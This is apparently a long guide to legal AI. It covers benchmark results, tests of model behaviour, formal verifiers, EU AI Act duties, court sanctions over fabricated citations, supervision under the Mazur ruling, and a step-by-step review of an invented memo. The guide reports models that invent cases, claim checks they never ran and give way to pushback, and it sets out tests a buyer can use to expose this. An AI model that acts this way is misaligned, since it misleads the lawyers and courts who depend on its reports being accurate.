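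The most demanding recent test of legal research, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is from the same company. Practising US lawyers wrote 413 open-ended questions, each with a reference answer and a list of points that a correct answer must contain. Thirteen AI models could search the web and a free case-law database for up to three hours per question. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required point and its cited sources passed a check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly.

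With partial credit, the same model earned 85.4% of the available points, so the 57% of its answers that fell short were not necessarily useless. But the missing points were often important. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one point that the lawyers had given the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion. In another 4.3%, every point was right but a cited web address was invalid or led to the wrong authority. A lawyer who received such an answer would have to redo part of the research to find out that it was correct.

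Newer models do better. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the live table of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%, and three other models scored 55.29%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 208 questions, the size of the benchmark's held-out test set. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the order of the leading models is unreliable. Price did not predict performance either. Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59 per question and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23.06, but both scored 55.29%. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42%, below the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.08%.

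Results also vary by field. The average across models was 48.8% in health law and 15.9% in family law, although the family law figure is based on only 22 questions. A firm that handles divorces should therefore not rely on a tool's overall score.

The kind of task matters even more, as three of Vals AI's tables show. *LegalBench* consists of short exercises, such as classifying a contract clause. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses 120 unpublished tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, in which an agent works through a set of files and produces documents. The same models rank well on the first and fail most of the last:

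| Model | Short exercises (*LegalBench*) | Research questions (*Legal Research Bench*) | Work on files (*HLAB-Vals-1.1*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% | 54.81% | 27.08% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.21% | 46.15% | 12.92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.99% | 38.94% | 12.08% |

Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because the research and file tests count a task as complete only if the model meets every criterion. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria in the file test. If a task has 35 criteria and a model meets each one 96.3% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete about 27% of such tasks. A vendor or critic could truthfully cite either figure for that model, so a buyer should ask whether a percentage counts criteria met or tasks completed.

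One limit of these tests is that an AI model marks the answers. In *Legal Research Bench*, the marking model agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87.4% of individual points, slightly more often than the lawyers agreed with one another, but many marks are still open to dispute. Drozdov and colleagues also report no score for lawyers answering the same questions. The newest tests run AI models in a standard set-up, whereas a firm buys a product with its own database, instructions and search. The tests indicate which kinds of work are difficult, but they do not give an error rate for CoCounsel or Lexis+ AI.

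Most of the tests also concern US law. Buyers elsewhere have fewer options, though *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) offers 532 research queries about Canadian case law. For most firms, the best evidence will be a trial on perhaps fifty past questions from their own practice whose answers they already know. A trial that small can expose a bad tool, but it cannot measure the error rate precisely enough to confirm that a tool is good. If a tool gets five questions wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

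Some products include an AI citation checker, which also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested checkers on 1,300 items, made up of excerpts from real appeal briefs with planted errors and case summaries written by AI. The best checker, a GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its combined score implies that only about 41% of its warnings were right. That share would probably be lower in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer than in the test.

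### How the model should behave

Even when a tool has good links and logs, its output can be impossible to check properly because of how its model writes. Six model behaviours matter most, and a buyer can test each one by asking questions they already know the answers to.

The system should visibly label any sentence that rests on the model's memory, because models recall law badly. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the search tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. Recall seems weakest for court decisions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were wrong, against 14.8% of their references to statutes. The vendor can have the software add the label to any legal statement that has no retrieved passage to support it, which is safer than asking the model to label its own statements.

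**Raising contrary authority.** The tenant's lawyer needs the contrary decision on forwarding addresses more than a fifth case in the tenant's favour. All thirteen models in the study by Drozdov and colleagues did worse on questions that required them to reconcile multiple or conflicting authorities. They answered 20.4% of those questions correctly, compared with 29.9% of the others. The buyer can take a past matter decided by an adverse case, ask the tool to argue the client's side, and see whether it mentions the case unprompted.

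**Stating what it could not establish.** The right answer to the deposit question depends on whether the tenant left a forwarding address. If the lawyer does not mention this, the tool should ask or make its conclusion conditional. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* links hallucination to answering from sparse facts, and warns that a model may build its whole answer on a user's mistaken premise. Dahl and colleagues had measured a version of this problem, in which models accepted false premises instead of correcting them. A buyer can test for this by asking what the court held in *Harlow v. Dunmore Lettings*, the invented case. The tool fails unless it says it can find no such case. But a tool could avoid all errors by declining every question, so the test should also count the answerable questions it declines.

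**The system should never claim a check it did not make.** A language model can easily write "I have verified these citations" whether or not it looked them up. A reviewer can test the claim against the log, because a real check leaves a record of a search or an opened document. Asking the same model a follow-up question is not a substitute for checking the log. In *Cork v Smith*, the judge queried a citation and the junior lawyer sent back another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate.

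**Expressing confidence that tracks accuracy.** A model is well calibrated if about 90 of every 100 answers it calls 90% certain are right. Dahl and colleagues found that the models they tested were poorly calibrated. The buyer can ask for a confidence level with every trial answer, group the answers by level, and compare each level with the share of answers that were right. If the "very confident" answers are right no more often than the rest, the reviewer should ignore the confidence levels.

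**The tool should not yield to mere pushback.** After the tool correctly answers that the landlord had 30 days, the tester says, without giving a reason, that the limit is 45. The tool should keep its answer and point to the current statute. The tester then supplies a real source that the tool had missed, and the answer should change. The test needs both steps because a tool that never changes its answer would pass the first. A tool that yields to pushback is especially risky for lawyers because they often start research wanting a particular answer.

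The companies that build the underlying models have published documents describing how they want them to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to express uncertainty when it matters, to be open about the actions they have taken, and not to change their position just to agree with a user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls for calibrated confidence and honesty about what Claude did and did not do. It also says Claude should volunteer relevant information, which comes close to a duty to raise contrary authority. The two documents support most of the behaviours on the list, at least in general terms.

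These documents are statements of intent, though, and do not report how often the models comply. A legal product also adds the vendor's own instructions. An instruction to write a persuasive brief for the client could discourage the model from volunteering adverse cases. The documents give a buyer a reasonable standard to hold a vendor to, but the tests have to be run on the finished product.

### A formal checker for each step

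Some researchers want to replace part of the human check with a mathematical one. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) describe a design they call "LLM proposes, verifier disposes", in which a language model (LLM) suggests each step of an argument and a separate program accepts or rejects it. They borrow the design from mathematics, where such pairs of programs have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

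The process starts with the text of a statute or a line of precedent, and the facts of a case. The language model translates the rules into a formal program. The proposed programming language builds on Catala, which was designed for statutes and represents law as general rules with exceptions. If one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two apply, it reports a conflict. If none applies, it uses the general rule, or reports a gap if that rule's conditions are not met either.

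The verifier is a small program that contains no language model. It checks that the formal rules fit together, that every possible input leads to a defined result, and that certain statements always hold, for example that a deadline never falls before the event that triggers it. It proves such a statement by searching for a counterexample and showing that none can exist. If a check fails, the language model receives the error and tries again. If all the checks pass, the system outputs a conclusion and a trace that lists the provision each step is based on and the value the step produced. The language model then explains the trace in ordinary prose. A mistake in that explanation cannot alter the verified result, though it could still mislead someone who reads only the explanation.

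Deadlines suit this method. Under German law, a one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, because there is no 31 February. If that day is a Sunday, the deadline moves to Monday. Each step is mechanical, and the verifier can check the calculation for every possible date. Tax calculations and benefit rules also suit this method. Translating the French rules on family benefits into Catala exposed an error in the official software.

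Terms such as "reasonable" limit the method. Legal theorists call them open-textured because their wording does not settle every case. Suppose a statute lets a landlord deduct reasonable cleaning costs, and the landlord deducts $400. A verifier can confirm that the memo addresses reasonableness at the right point and that the tenant's refund follows if the charge was reasonable, but it cannot determine whether the charge was reasonable. Heydari and Leowald accept this, and on such questions they promise only that the argument is complete and its steps are logically connected. Their example is a US constitutional test with five factors, including whether an activity is "economic in nature". The verifier ensures that the analysis covers all five, and the language model judges each one.

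They reply that precedent gradually closes these gaps. Once a court has held that a moped counts as a vehicle banned from a park because it is motorised and dangerous to pedestrians, the ban also covers a similar scooter. This works for close copies, but an ambulance raises a consideration that the court did not weigh in the moped case, and someone has to decide whether a new set of facts is more like the scooter or the ambulance. Litigated cases tend to be about that question. Linna and Linna similarly conclude that technical improvements to legal AI solve narrow problems but not those that require discretion.

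A second limit applies even to deadlines. The verifier proves that a result follows from the formal rules, not that the rules match the law. If the language model translated last year's statute, the system would prove that the landlord has 45 days, even though that deadline is out of date. In one study that translated French tax law into code, the output obeyed Catala's grammar 88.8% of the time, but grammatical code can still state the wrong rule. A lawyer therefore has to check the translation. This is more worthwhile for a rule that a firm applies thousands of times than for a question that arises once, because one careful check serves every later case. Heydari and Leowald's design is still a proposal that firms cannot buy, and they have not yet tested it against ordinary legal AI.

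### What Article 13 asks of providers

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act turns part of this list into law for high-risk systems, including the courts' tools from December 2027. Besides making the output interpretable for deployers, providers must supply clear and complete instructions for use, which cover:

- the system's intended purpose, and its tested level of accuracy with the measures used
- known circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks
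- where applicable, information that helps deployers explain and interpret the output
- the human oversight measures, including technical ones
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance, and the maintenance it needs
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

The logs themselves come from Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

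The duty to state accuracy may be the most useful one for a court, because it would require a provider to publish a figure and how it was measured. But the article does not expressly require a separate figure for each legal task, so a provider might report 88% on short exercises for a tool that judges will use to research difficult points of law. The article also does not mention links to exact passages, contrary authority, or the dates a database covers, although a court could argue that it cannot interpret a research answer without them.

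Law firms mostly fall outside these rules, so they have to obtain the same things by contract. A firm can ask for the Article 13 information, along with the passage links, search dates and notice of model changes, and can make the purchase conditional on a trial with its own questions. Small firms and legal aid offices have little bargaining power with a large publisher, but they can still run the trial. If a tool does not show its sources, they can limit it to work they can check without those sources.

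## Assigning responsibility before the system is used

Before using a legal AI system, an organisation has to decide which tasks the system may do, who reviews the results, who may reject them, who signs, what record to keep and who controls the final version. Otherwise, people will improvise at the deadline, often by assuming that a colleague has already checked the work.

A list of permitted tasks should name the tool, the kind of work and the jurisdiction. A rule that "lawyers may use AI for research" leaves open whether the tenant's lawyer can rely on a tool that covers other states well but the tenant's state poorly. A firm that bans AI still needs checks. ComplexDiscovery describes a firm that barred employees from drafting legal documents with AI but still filed a brief citing four invented cases. Two other lawyers were listed on the brief, and the firm conceded only that "further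 review should have been undertaken" when it addressed supervision. A ban may even make such errors harder to catch, because reviewers who believe nobody uses AI have less reason to look for them.

Adding reviewers helps only if each one knows what to check. Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* reports on a joint brief that one lawyer wrote using AI. A second lawyer reviewed it for form and argument structure, and a third reviewed the final draft. The lawyer who wrote the brief had not checked all the citations, and none of the three lawyers caught the errors. Whoever assigns the work should therefore specify who will look up the cited authorities.

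Any reviewer needs knowledge, time and authority, and the firm also needs a rule for disagreements. If an associate rejects the deposit letter and a partner wants to send it anyway, the partner should have to overrule the associate in writing and sign the letter personally. Whoever signs a document should first read it and the reviewer's notes.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, provides a useful model for record-keeping in its guidance *Effective supervision*. The SRA expects firms to be able to show what supervision they chose for each area of work and why. Emails, file notes and time records can show that the supervision took place, and firms do not have to record every informal conversation about a draft.

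One person should lock the document after the review so that the reviewed version is the one filed. If anyone later changes a citation or legal statement, the document should go back to the reviewer.

### Where reviews have broken down

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* was a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and a Mississippi city. Both sides filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases. The four lawyers learned that their own filings cited fake cases only when the court couldn't find the cases and ordered them to explain. The *Sanctions Order* from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi describes what each lawyer had done.

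The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm. She used a research tool built for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, and the court found that she knew this. Her firm's written policy required lawyers to verify the tool's output independently, but she did not. The city's local counsel, the Mississippi lawyer whose participation allowed her to appear there, had let her put his signature on earlier filings that he had not read, and she did so again.

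The process therefore broke down in three places: the lawyer used the tool for a task it was not designed for, she skipped the required verification, and the second signer did not review the work. A more detailed policy might not have helped, since this one clearly required verification and a partner ignored it. But local counsel would have found the problem in minutes by looking up the cases.

The plaintiff's lead lawyer worked alone and had no AI policy. Her local counsel discussed the substance of the drafts with her but did not check the citations. The lead lawyer apologised at a hearing in January 2026. Two months later, in another court, she filed two more documents containing nonexistent authorities.

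Judge Sharion Aycock issued the sanctions on 8 June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. She removed all four lawyers from the case and barred the two who had drafted the filings from appearing in her district for two years. She fined those two $2,500 and $3,500, and each local counsel $1,000. The city's lead lawyer had argued that her legal points were correct even though the cases were fake. The judge gave her no credit for this, agreeing with another court that had called such a coincidence a "stroke of pure luck". The clients lost their trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers.

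EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* discusses *Johnson v. Dunn*, the Alabama case from which Judge Aycock took that phrase. The paper concludes that institutional rules alone offer no protection when individual lawyers ignore their duty to verify. This is true of written rules, but an institution can also block filing until a second person has checked every citation, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the drafter's diligence.

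In *JMOR Properties v. Artist Alley Townhomes*, the failure came later in the process, when control of the final version broke down and the uncorrected draft reached the court. Lawyers for the chief executive of MyPillow, an American bedding company, also said that a brief with nearly 30 defective citations was an uncorrected draft. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned over fake citations and draft brief explanation*, Judge Wang examined the Word drafts and an email about final edits but was not persuaded, citing contradictory statements and a lack of corroborating evidence. A firm therefore needs a clear record of versions, both to avoid filing the wrong draft and to prove that it was an accident if it happens.

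The third failure involved Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms. In April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court, in the case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained fabricated citations and misquoted authorities. Opposing lawyers publicly identified some of the errors, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). The firm tells its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" in a course they must take before they get access to AI tools.

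Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a partner at the firm apologised to the judge and acknowledged that the firm had not properly reviewed the citations or followed its own protocols. The firm's standard review process also failed to detect the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. The failure was therefore in the review's citation check. The urgency of the motion may have contributed, since people tend to cut checks when time is short. The firm later reviewed all its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

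### *Mazur* and the limits of delegation

In England and Wales, a solicitor who delegates litigation without supervising it can commit a crime. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain activities, including the conduct of litigation, to authorised people such as solicitors. *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* concerned how much of this work they may delegate.

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys wanted to recover its fees from Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. According to Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026), a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers, issued the claim online. Peter Middleton, an employee without a practising certificate, signed the particulars of claim, which set out the case against Mazur and Stuart. They objected that he was unlawfully conducting litigation.

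In 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon held in the High Court that unauthorised employees could support a solicitor conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The Law Gazette reported that the ruling seemed to criminalise routine delegation and cast doubt on how law centres and legal aid practices worked.

On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal upheld an appeal by the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, a professional body for lawyers who mostly qualify by a different route from solicitors. The court held that in the Act, the "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while to "carry on" that activity means to direct and control the tasks and take responsibility for them. When a paralegal prepares and issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf, the solicitor, not the paralegal, is therefore carrying on the litigation.

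Delegating to an unauthorised person is lawful only if the solicitor really is in charge. Delegation requires "proper direction, management supervision and control", according to the judgment quoted in Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026). How much control is appropriate depends on the circumstances. Lady Justice Andrews framed the question as whether the unauthorised person is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". Civil Litigation Brief warns that without appropriate supervision, both the solicitor and the unauthorised person commit an offence.

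The court left the details of supervision to the regulators. One of them, the SRA, had argued for a narrower role for unauthorised staff and now had to explain how to supervise a wider one. The SRA (2026) published its revised guidance on 12 June. The guidance grew from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*.

Under the guidance, solicitors can direct a case through specific instructions or through a standard process that refers unusual issues to them. In one of the SRA's examples, which it considers could comply, a solicitor in a personal injury practice supervises staff through structured workflows, regular meetings and quality checks. In another, a solicitor with their own caseload supervises ten paralegals and reviews their work only every few months, which the SRA would not accept as effective supervision. A supervisor who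 checks only a sample should include work that the employee did not ask them to look at.

### When software does part of the work

Legal Futures reports that the guidance also allows firms to use AI tools to support supervision, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work it produces. Neither *Mazur* nor the Act establishes how much of the work software may do.

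One reasonable way to apply the Court of Appeal's four words is to treat each as a separate requirement. Direction requires a solicitor to decide what the tool should produce and for what purpose. Management requires someone to choose who may use the tool, on which cases, and with how much time for review. Supervision requires a person to examine the work, and control requires someone who can stop it before it leaves the firm. If a solicitor approves a tool once and never looks at its output again, there is some management but little supervision or control.

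The person using the software is often a paralegal working under a solicitor. Suppose the paralegal asks a tool whether to sue, follows its answer, and issues the claim it drafts, while the solicitor's name stays on the file. Software cannot commit an offence, but the paralegal and the solicitor could both be at risk, because on Lady Justice Andrews's test the paralegal is probably not acting on the solicitor's behalf in any real sense.

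Some of the SRA's advice on supervising people applies poorly to software. A supervisor can check less of a person's work if that person has long done similar work well. A tool's record is less reliable because the vendor can change the model without the user noticing, so a firm should return to closer checks after any update. The SRA also expects employees to raise problems in good time, and supervisors to discuss the work with them directly. A research tool may give no warning that the deposit question has become unusual. The paralegal who used it has to recognise this and tell the solicitor, so paralegals need training in how the tool fails.

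### Whether the lawyer becomes a fuse

Datoo argues from *Mazur* that AI could turn lawyers into fuses, who take the blame when work they didn't control goes wrong. Firms increasingly divide legal work among junior staff, outside suppliers and software, so no single lawyer directs all of it. But legal responsibility still falls on the person named on the document. If a firm changes how it produces work without changing who has control, the lawyer who signs becomes responsible for decisions made elsewhere. Clients contribute to this when they rely on a named professional mainly as someone to hold liable.

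The cases on invented citations are weak evidence for this argument, because every lawyer in *Withers* could have looked up the cited cases before filing. The judge also held the drafters more responsible than the local counsel, so liability did not fall only on whoever signed. The city's local counsel came closest to simply taking the blame for other people's errors, but only because he had chosen to let them use his signature.

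Under *Mazur*, the arrangement is also unlawful in at least some of the cases Datoo fears. In English litigation, a solicitor who supplies only a name is not carrying on the litigation, and naming that solicitor on the file does not change that. Datoo accepts that lawful delegation requires real control and does not think lawyers must become fuses. But regulators may discover a nominal arrangement only after it has caused harm, so the rule doesn't prevent lawyers from ending up in this position.

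The argument is most convincing for people who can't set their own workload. For example, an associate might have to approve forty AI-drafted letters a day at a price the partners agreed with the client. The associate could check any one letter but not all forty, and sanctioning the associate would not change the workload that caused the problem. A firm can reduce this risk by naming the partner who sets the workload as jointly responsible for the review, and by letting the associate stop work when there isn't enough time to review properly.

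### What the provider, the firm and the individual answer for

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

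These duties will apply to the courts' tools from December 2027, but mostly not to law firms. Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A court that adapted a general chatbot to help its judges apply the law to cases could therefore take on the provider's duties, including testing and documentation.

Under SRA rules in England and Wales, individual solicitors remain accountable for the work they supervise, and firms must have an effective system for supervising client matters. Each firm's compliance officer must also take reasonable steps to make sure the firm follows the rules. A firm cannot satisfy its own duty just by showing that a solicitor signed off on the work.

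Most American states base their professional conduct rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 5.1 requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make similar efforts for that person. Rule 5.3 applies the same approach to help from nonlawyers, including outside services, and the ABA treats the rule as relevant to generative AI. Under both rules, supervisors are responsible for someone else's misconduct if they order or knowingly approve it, or if they learn of it in time to limit the harm and do not act.

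A partner who never saw the faulty filing can still breach these rules by failing to set up reasonable measures, but the rules do not make the partner automatically liable for every error. At the tenant's firm, a managing partner who bought a tool and gave no instructions for checking its output would be in a much weaker position than one whose associate had bypassed a working filing block.

The signer of a court filing also remains responsible for it. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires signers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law, and courts judge that inquiry as of signing. A lawyer who later corrects a fake citation may receive a lighter sanction but has still broken the rule. The provider's faults do not excuse the signer, although the firm may have a claim against the provider under their contract.

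### Agents that take procedural steps

An AI agent can draft a claim, file it, serve it on the other side, or choose the next step in the case. Datoo notes that the Legal Services Act does not specify when software stops being a lawyer's tool and in substance begins to carry out part of the litigation. If the agent chooses the steps and a solicitor reviews them only nominally, it is doubtful that the solicitor is conducting the case.

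The consequences are also harder to undo. A partner can throw away a bad draft, but a filed document may start a deadline or reveal the client's position. Artzt and deVadoss point out in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that when several agents work in sequence, later agents may treat an earlier agent's mistake as fact. Suppose the tenant sues for the deposit, and the first agent misreads the date on which the landlord received the claim. The second agent calculates the landlord's deadline from that date, and the third requests judgment by default. Both steps would be reasonable if the date were right, but the landlord still has a week to respond.

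Artzt and deVadoss want the law to focus on who delegated authority to the system. An organisation that lets an agent act without prior review would take on legal duties because it made that choice. It should define the agent's authority in advance and require human review at clear thresholds. Their proposal partly answers Datoo's worry, because responsibility would fall on the organisation that set up the process as well as the person at the end of it.

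The SRA's guidance helps to locate those thresholds. The regulator warns of enforcement when an unauthorised person makes substantive decisions, determines strategy, or deals with courts and opponents as though responsible for the case. A cautious firm could apply this list, which concerns people, to agents as well. An agent could prepare a claim or add a deadline to the calendar for a lawyer to check, but a lawyer would approve each filing, settlement offer, admission and substantive message to the other side immediately before it went out.

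The insurance broker Marsh notes that under *Mazur* some tasks need approval before anyone does them and others need less supervision. For example, a standard process could let an agent send routine appointment reminders. A language model may not notice when a routine matter has become unusual, so fixed rules outside the model are safer. The software could stop the agent whenever a deadline is less than five days away or the landlord mentions a counterclaim. The most dependable restriction is not to give the agent a password for the court's filing system.

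### A role sheet for an invented firm

Pell Street Law is an invented American firm that represents tenants in one state. It has two partners, an associate and a paralegal. Its assignment of roles fits on one page:

| Matter | Person | Duty and limits | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Ortega, managing partner | Allows the research tool for deposit memos, letters and claims under this state's law. Any other use needs her permission. She retests the tool after each model change. | Dated list with reasons; test results |
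| Using the tool | Lund, paralegal | Runs the search and passes on the question, answer and sources. Tells Haddad if the facts are unusual. May not send the result outside the firm. | Prompts and sources in the client's file |
| Review | Haddad, associate | Checks every authority against an independent source and compares the draft with the client's facts. | A result for each authority, with corrections |
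| Workload | Ortega | Gives Haddad enough time for each review and shares responsibility if she does not. | Weekly review hours |
| Rejection | Haddad | May stop any document. Only Brandt can overrule this, in writing, and he then answers for the disputed point. | The objection and Brandt's reasons |
| Signature | Brandt, litigation partner | Reads the document and Haddad's notes before signing. Does the same for drafts from lawyers at other firms. Never lends his signature. | Signed copy with the review notes |
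| Final version | Lund | Locks the reviewed text and compares it with the copy about to go out. Returns any legal change to Haddad. | Version history and copy as filed |
| Agent's actions | Brandt | Approves each filing, offer, admission and substantive message. He alone holds the court filing password. | Approval with the exact text |
| Absence | Ortega | Takes over Haddad's or Brandt's role. If she is also away, no AI-assisted document goes out. | Note of the substitution |
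| Errors | Ortega | Stops the affected use, searches other files for the same error, and makes sure the client and court receive a correction where necessary. | Error log and changes to this sheet |

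## Checking an AI legal output step by step

A reviewer checks a legal AI output by comparing each part of it with something the AI system did not produce, such as a published decision, the client's file or the reviewer's own research. Koenecke and colleagues consider verification the hardest and most important technical problem in legal AI, because a wrong answer can look reasonable. They also warn that lawyers who use AI to save time may not spend the time they save on checking.

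The procedure has nine steps, and an invented memo shows what each one adds. A client of Pell Street Law is suing her former landlord because a leak ruined her belongings. The landlord has asked the court to dismiss the claim as late. Lund, the paralegal, asks the firm's research tool whether the client sued in time, and the tool produces a memo that makes twelve claims:

| No. | Claim | Source given |
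|---|---|---|
| 1 | The leak ruined the belongings on 10 March 2023. | Client's email |
| 2 | A tenant has three years to sue over damaged belongings. | Code § 210 |
| 3 | The three years start on the day of the damage. | *Bexley v. Corran* |
| 4 | The filing date counts, not the date the landlord receives the claim. | Court Rule 3 |
| 5 | The client filed on 1 June 2026. | Court receipt |
| 6 | The clock stops while a defendant is outside the state. | Code § 218 |
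| 7 | It stops only for absences of more than 30 days. | Code § 218 |
| 8 | The landlord was away from 1 June to 28 September 2024, or 120 days. | Landlord's letter |
| 9 | Courts apply § 218 generously to tenants. | *Sarn v. Holloway Court* |
| 10 | The clock stops even if the landlord still owns property in the state. | *Dace v. Merrin* |
| 11 | The 120 days move the deadline from 10 March to 8 July 2026. | None |
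| 12 | The client therefore sued in time. | None |

### The nine steps

Each step catches some errors and misses others, and skipping it usually leaves a trace that a supervisor or auditor can look for.

| Step | Catches | Cannot catch | Sign that someone skipped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down a provisional view | Issues the output never raises | Issues the reviewer does not know about | No note from before the reviewer opened the output |
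| 2. Split the output into claims | Statements without a source, hidden among cited ones | Whether any claim is true | One approval for the whole document |
| 3. Find each source in an independent database | Invented cases and statutes | Real sources that don't support the claim | No copy of the source on file, or only a chatbot's word for it |
| 4. Compare quotations | Invented or altered words | Accurate words taken out of context | Quoted words that are missing from the source |
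| 5. Read whether the source supports the claim | Misgrounded citations | Later changes in the law | Notes that give no page or paragraph |
| 6. Check that it is still good law and binds this court | Outdated rules, overruled cases, decisions this court need not follow | Relevant law that the output never cites | No dated record of a citator search |
| 7. Compare the facts with the file | Wrong dates, names and events | Facts missing from the file | Facts that someone traced only to the prompt |
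| 8. Test each inference | Gaps in the reasoning, wrong arithmetic | False or incomplete premises | No separate calculation of the deadline |
| 9. Search afresh | Missing and contrary authority | Whatever the new search also misses | No searches on file except the AI tool's own |

Sometimes the document itself shows that nobody read it through. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York case in which a brief still contained a chatbot's line beginning "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text".

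Before reading the memo, Haddad, the associate who reviews the firm's AI work, writes a short note. She writes that the damage happened in March 2023 and tenants have three years to sue, so the claim looks late unless something extended the deadline. The most important part of the memo is therefore its analysis of whether anything did, because without the 120-day pause, the client sued 83 days late.

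She then numbers each claim, including those with no citation, because one sentence can contain several. Suppose the memo reads, "Since courts apply § 218 generously and owning local property makes no difference, the clock stopped for 120 days", with a single case at the end. A reader could easily assume that the case supports all three points.

**Checking the sources.** Haddad looks up every case by name and by citation in a database maintained by a court or legal publisher. She cannot find *Sarn v. Holloway Court*, and its volume and page number lead to an unrelated decision. When a citation fails in this way, she checks for a typing error before concluding that the AI tool invented the case.

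A matching name in the search results is not enough to confirm that a case exists, because real decisions now discuss invented cases. A search for an invented case may return the order that sanctioned the lawyer who cited it, so the reviewer has to open the decision itself. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent invented cases.

Haddad deletes claim 9 and its citation because no other source supports the statement that courts apply § 218 generously. According to Vaquill AI, a legal data company, an Oregon federal court held in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* that removing fake cases but leaving the statements of law in place was not a correction, and called it a cover-up.

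*Dace v. Merrin* exists, and the memo quotes it word for word. But Haddad reads the surrounding page and sees that the quoted sentence summarises one side's argument, and that the court decided the case on another ground. The decision therefore leaves open whether owning property in the state makes a difference, and claim 10 has no support.

A federal judge in Brooklyn has treated this kind of reading as part of a lawyer's basic duty. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026), she held in *Mercante v. Tarzia* that lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of," the authorities they rely on. A court rule that UNC Law Library quotes requires filers to verify that authorities exist and are "accurately cited". If that rule is interpreted narrowly, a lawyer could satisfy it by checking names, page numbers and quotations, and still rely on *Dace*.

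Next, Haddad compares § 218 with the current official code. The legislature raised the minimum absence from 30 days to 90 in 2021, so claim 7 is out of date. The landlord's 120-day absence came after the change, so the 90-day minimum applies, and the absence still meets it.

She also checks which courts decided the cases. *Bexley v. Corran* comes from the state's highest court, so the trial court must follow it. The trial court could consider a decision from another state but would not have to follow it. The citator shows that no later decision has overruled or limited *Bexley*.

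**Facts and inferences.** Haddad compares the memo's dates with the original documents, not with Lund's prompt, because any mistake in the prompt would reappear in the memo. The dates are right. While reading the lease, she notices that it names a local company, Northgate Management, as the landlord's agent for receiving court papers. Nothing in the memo conflicts with this, but she notes it.

Then she recalculates the deadline. Adding 120 days to 10 March 2026 gives 8 July, so the arithmetic in claim 11 is correct. She also asks what else must be true for the conclusion to follow. The pause in § 218 must apply to this landlord, and the memo doesn't cover whether any exception excludes him.

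By this point Haddad has found an invented case, a misgrounded citation and an outdated rule. If she stopped after correcting them, the memo would look better and its conclusion would still seem right.

**Searching afresh.** Haddad now puts the memo aside and researches the landlord's best argument by looking for situations in which a defendant's absence does not stop the clock. She checks the code's index, a practice guide on time limits and the citator's list of decisions that apply § 218. Two of those decisions mention § 97, which is in a separate chapter on delivering court papers. Under § 97, the clock keeps running if an absent defendant has an agent in the state who can accept those papers.

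The landlord had such an agent, so the deadline stayed at 10 March 2026 and the client sued too late. The AI tool may have missed § 97 because that section is about delivering papers and its text has little in common with a question about deadlines.

None of the twelve claims mentions § 97, but Haddad's earlier notes helped her find it. From them she knew to look for limits on the pause and had a fact to test against those limits. According to Williams, the New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI-generated research with human research. Following that advice takes time, and a rushed reviewer is most likely to drop the final step.

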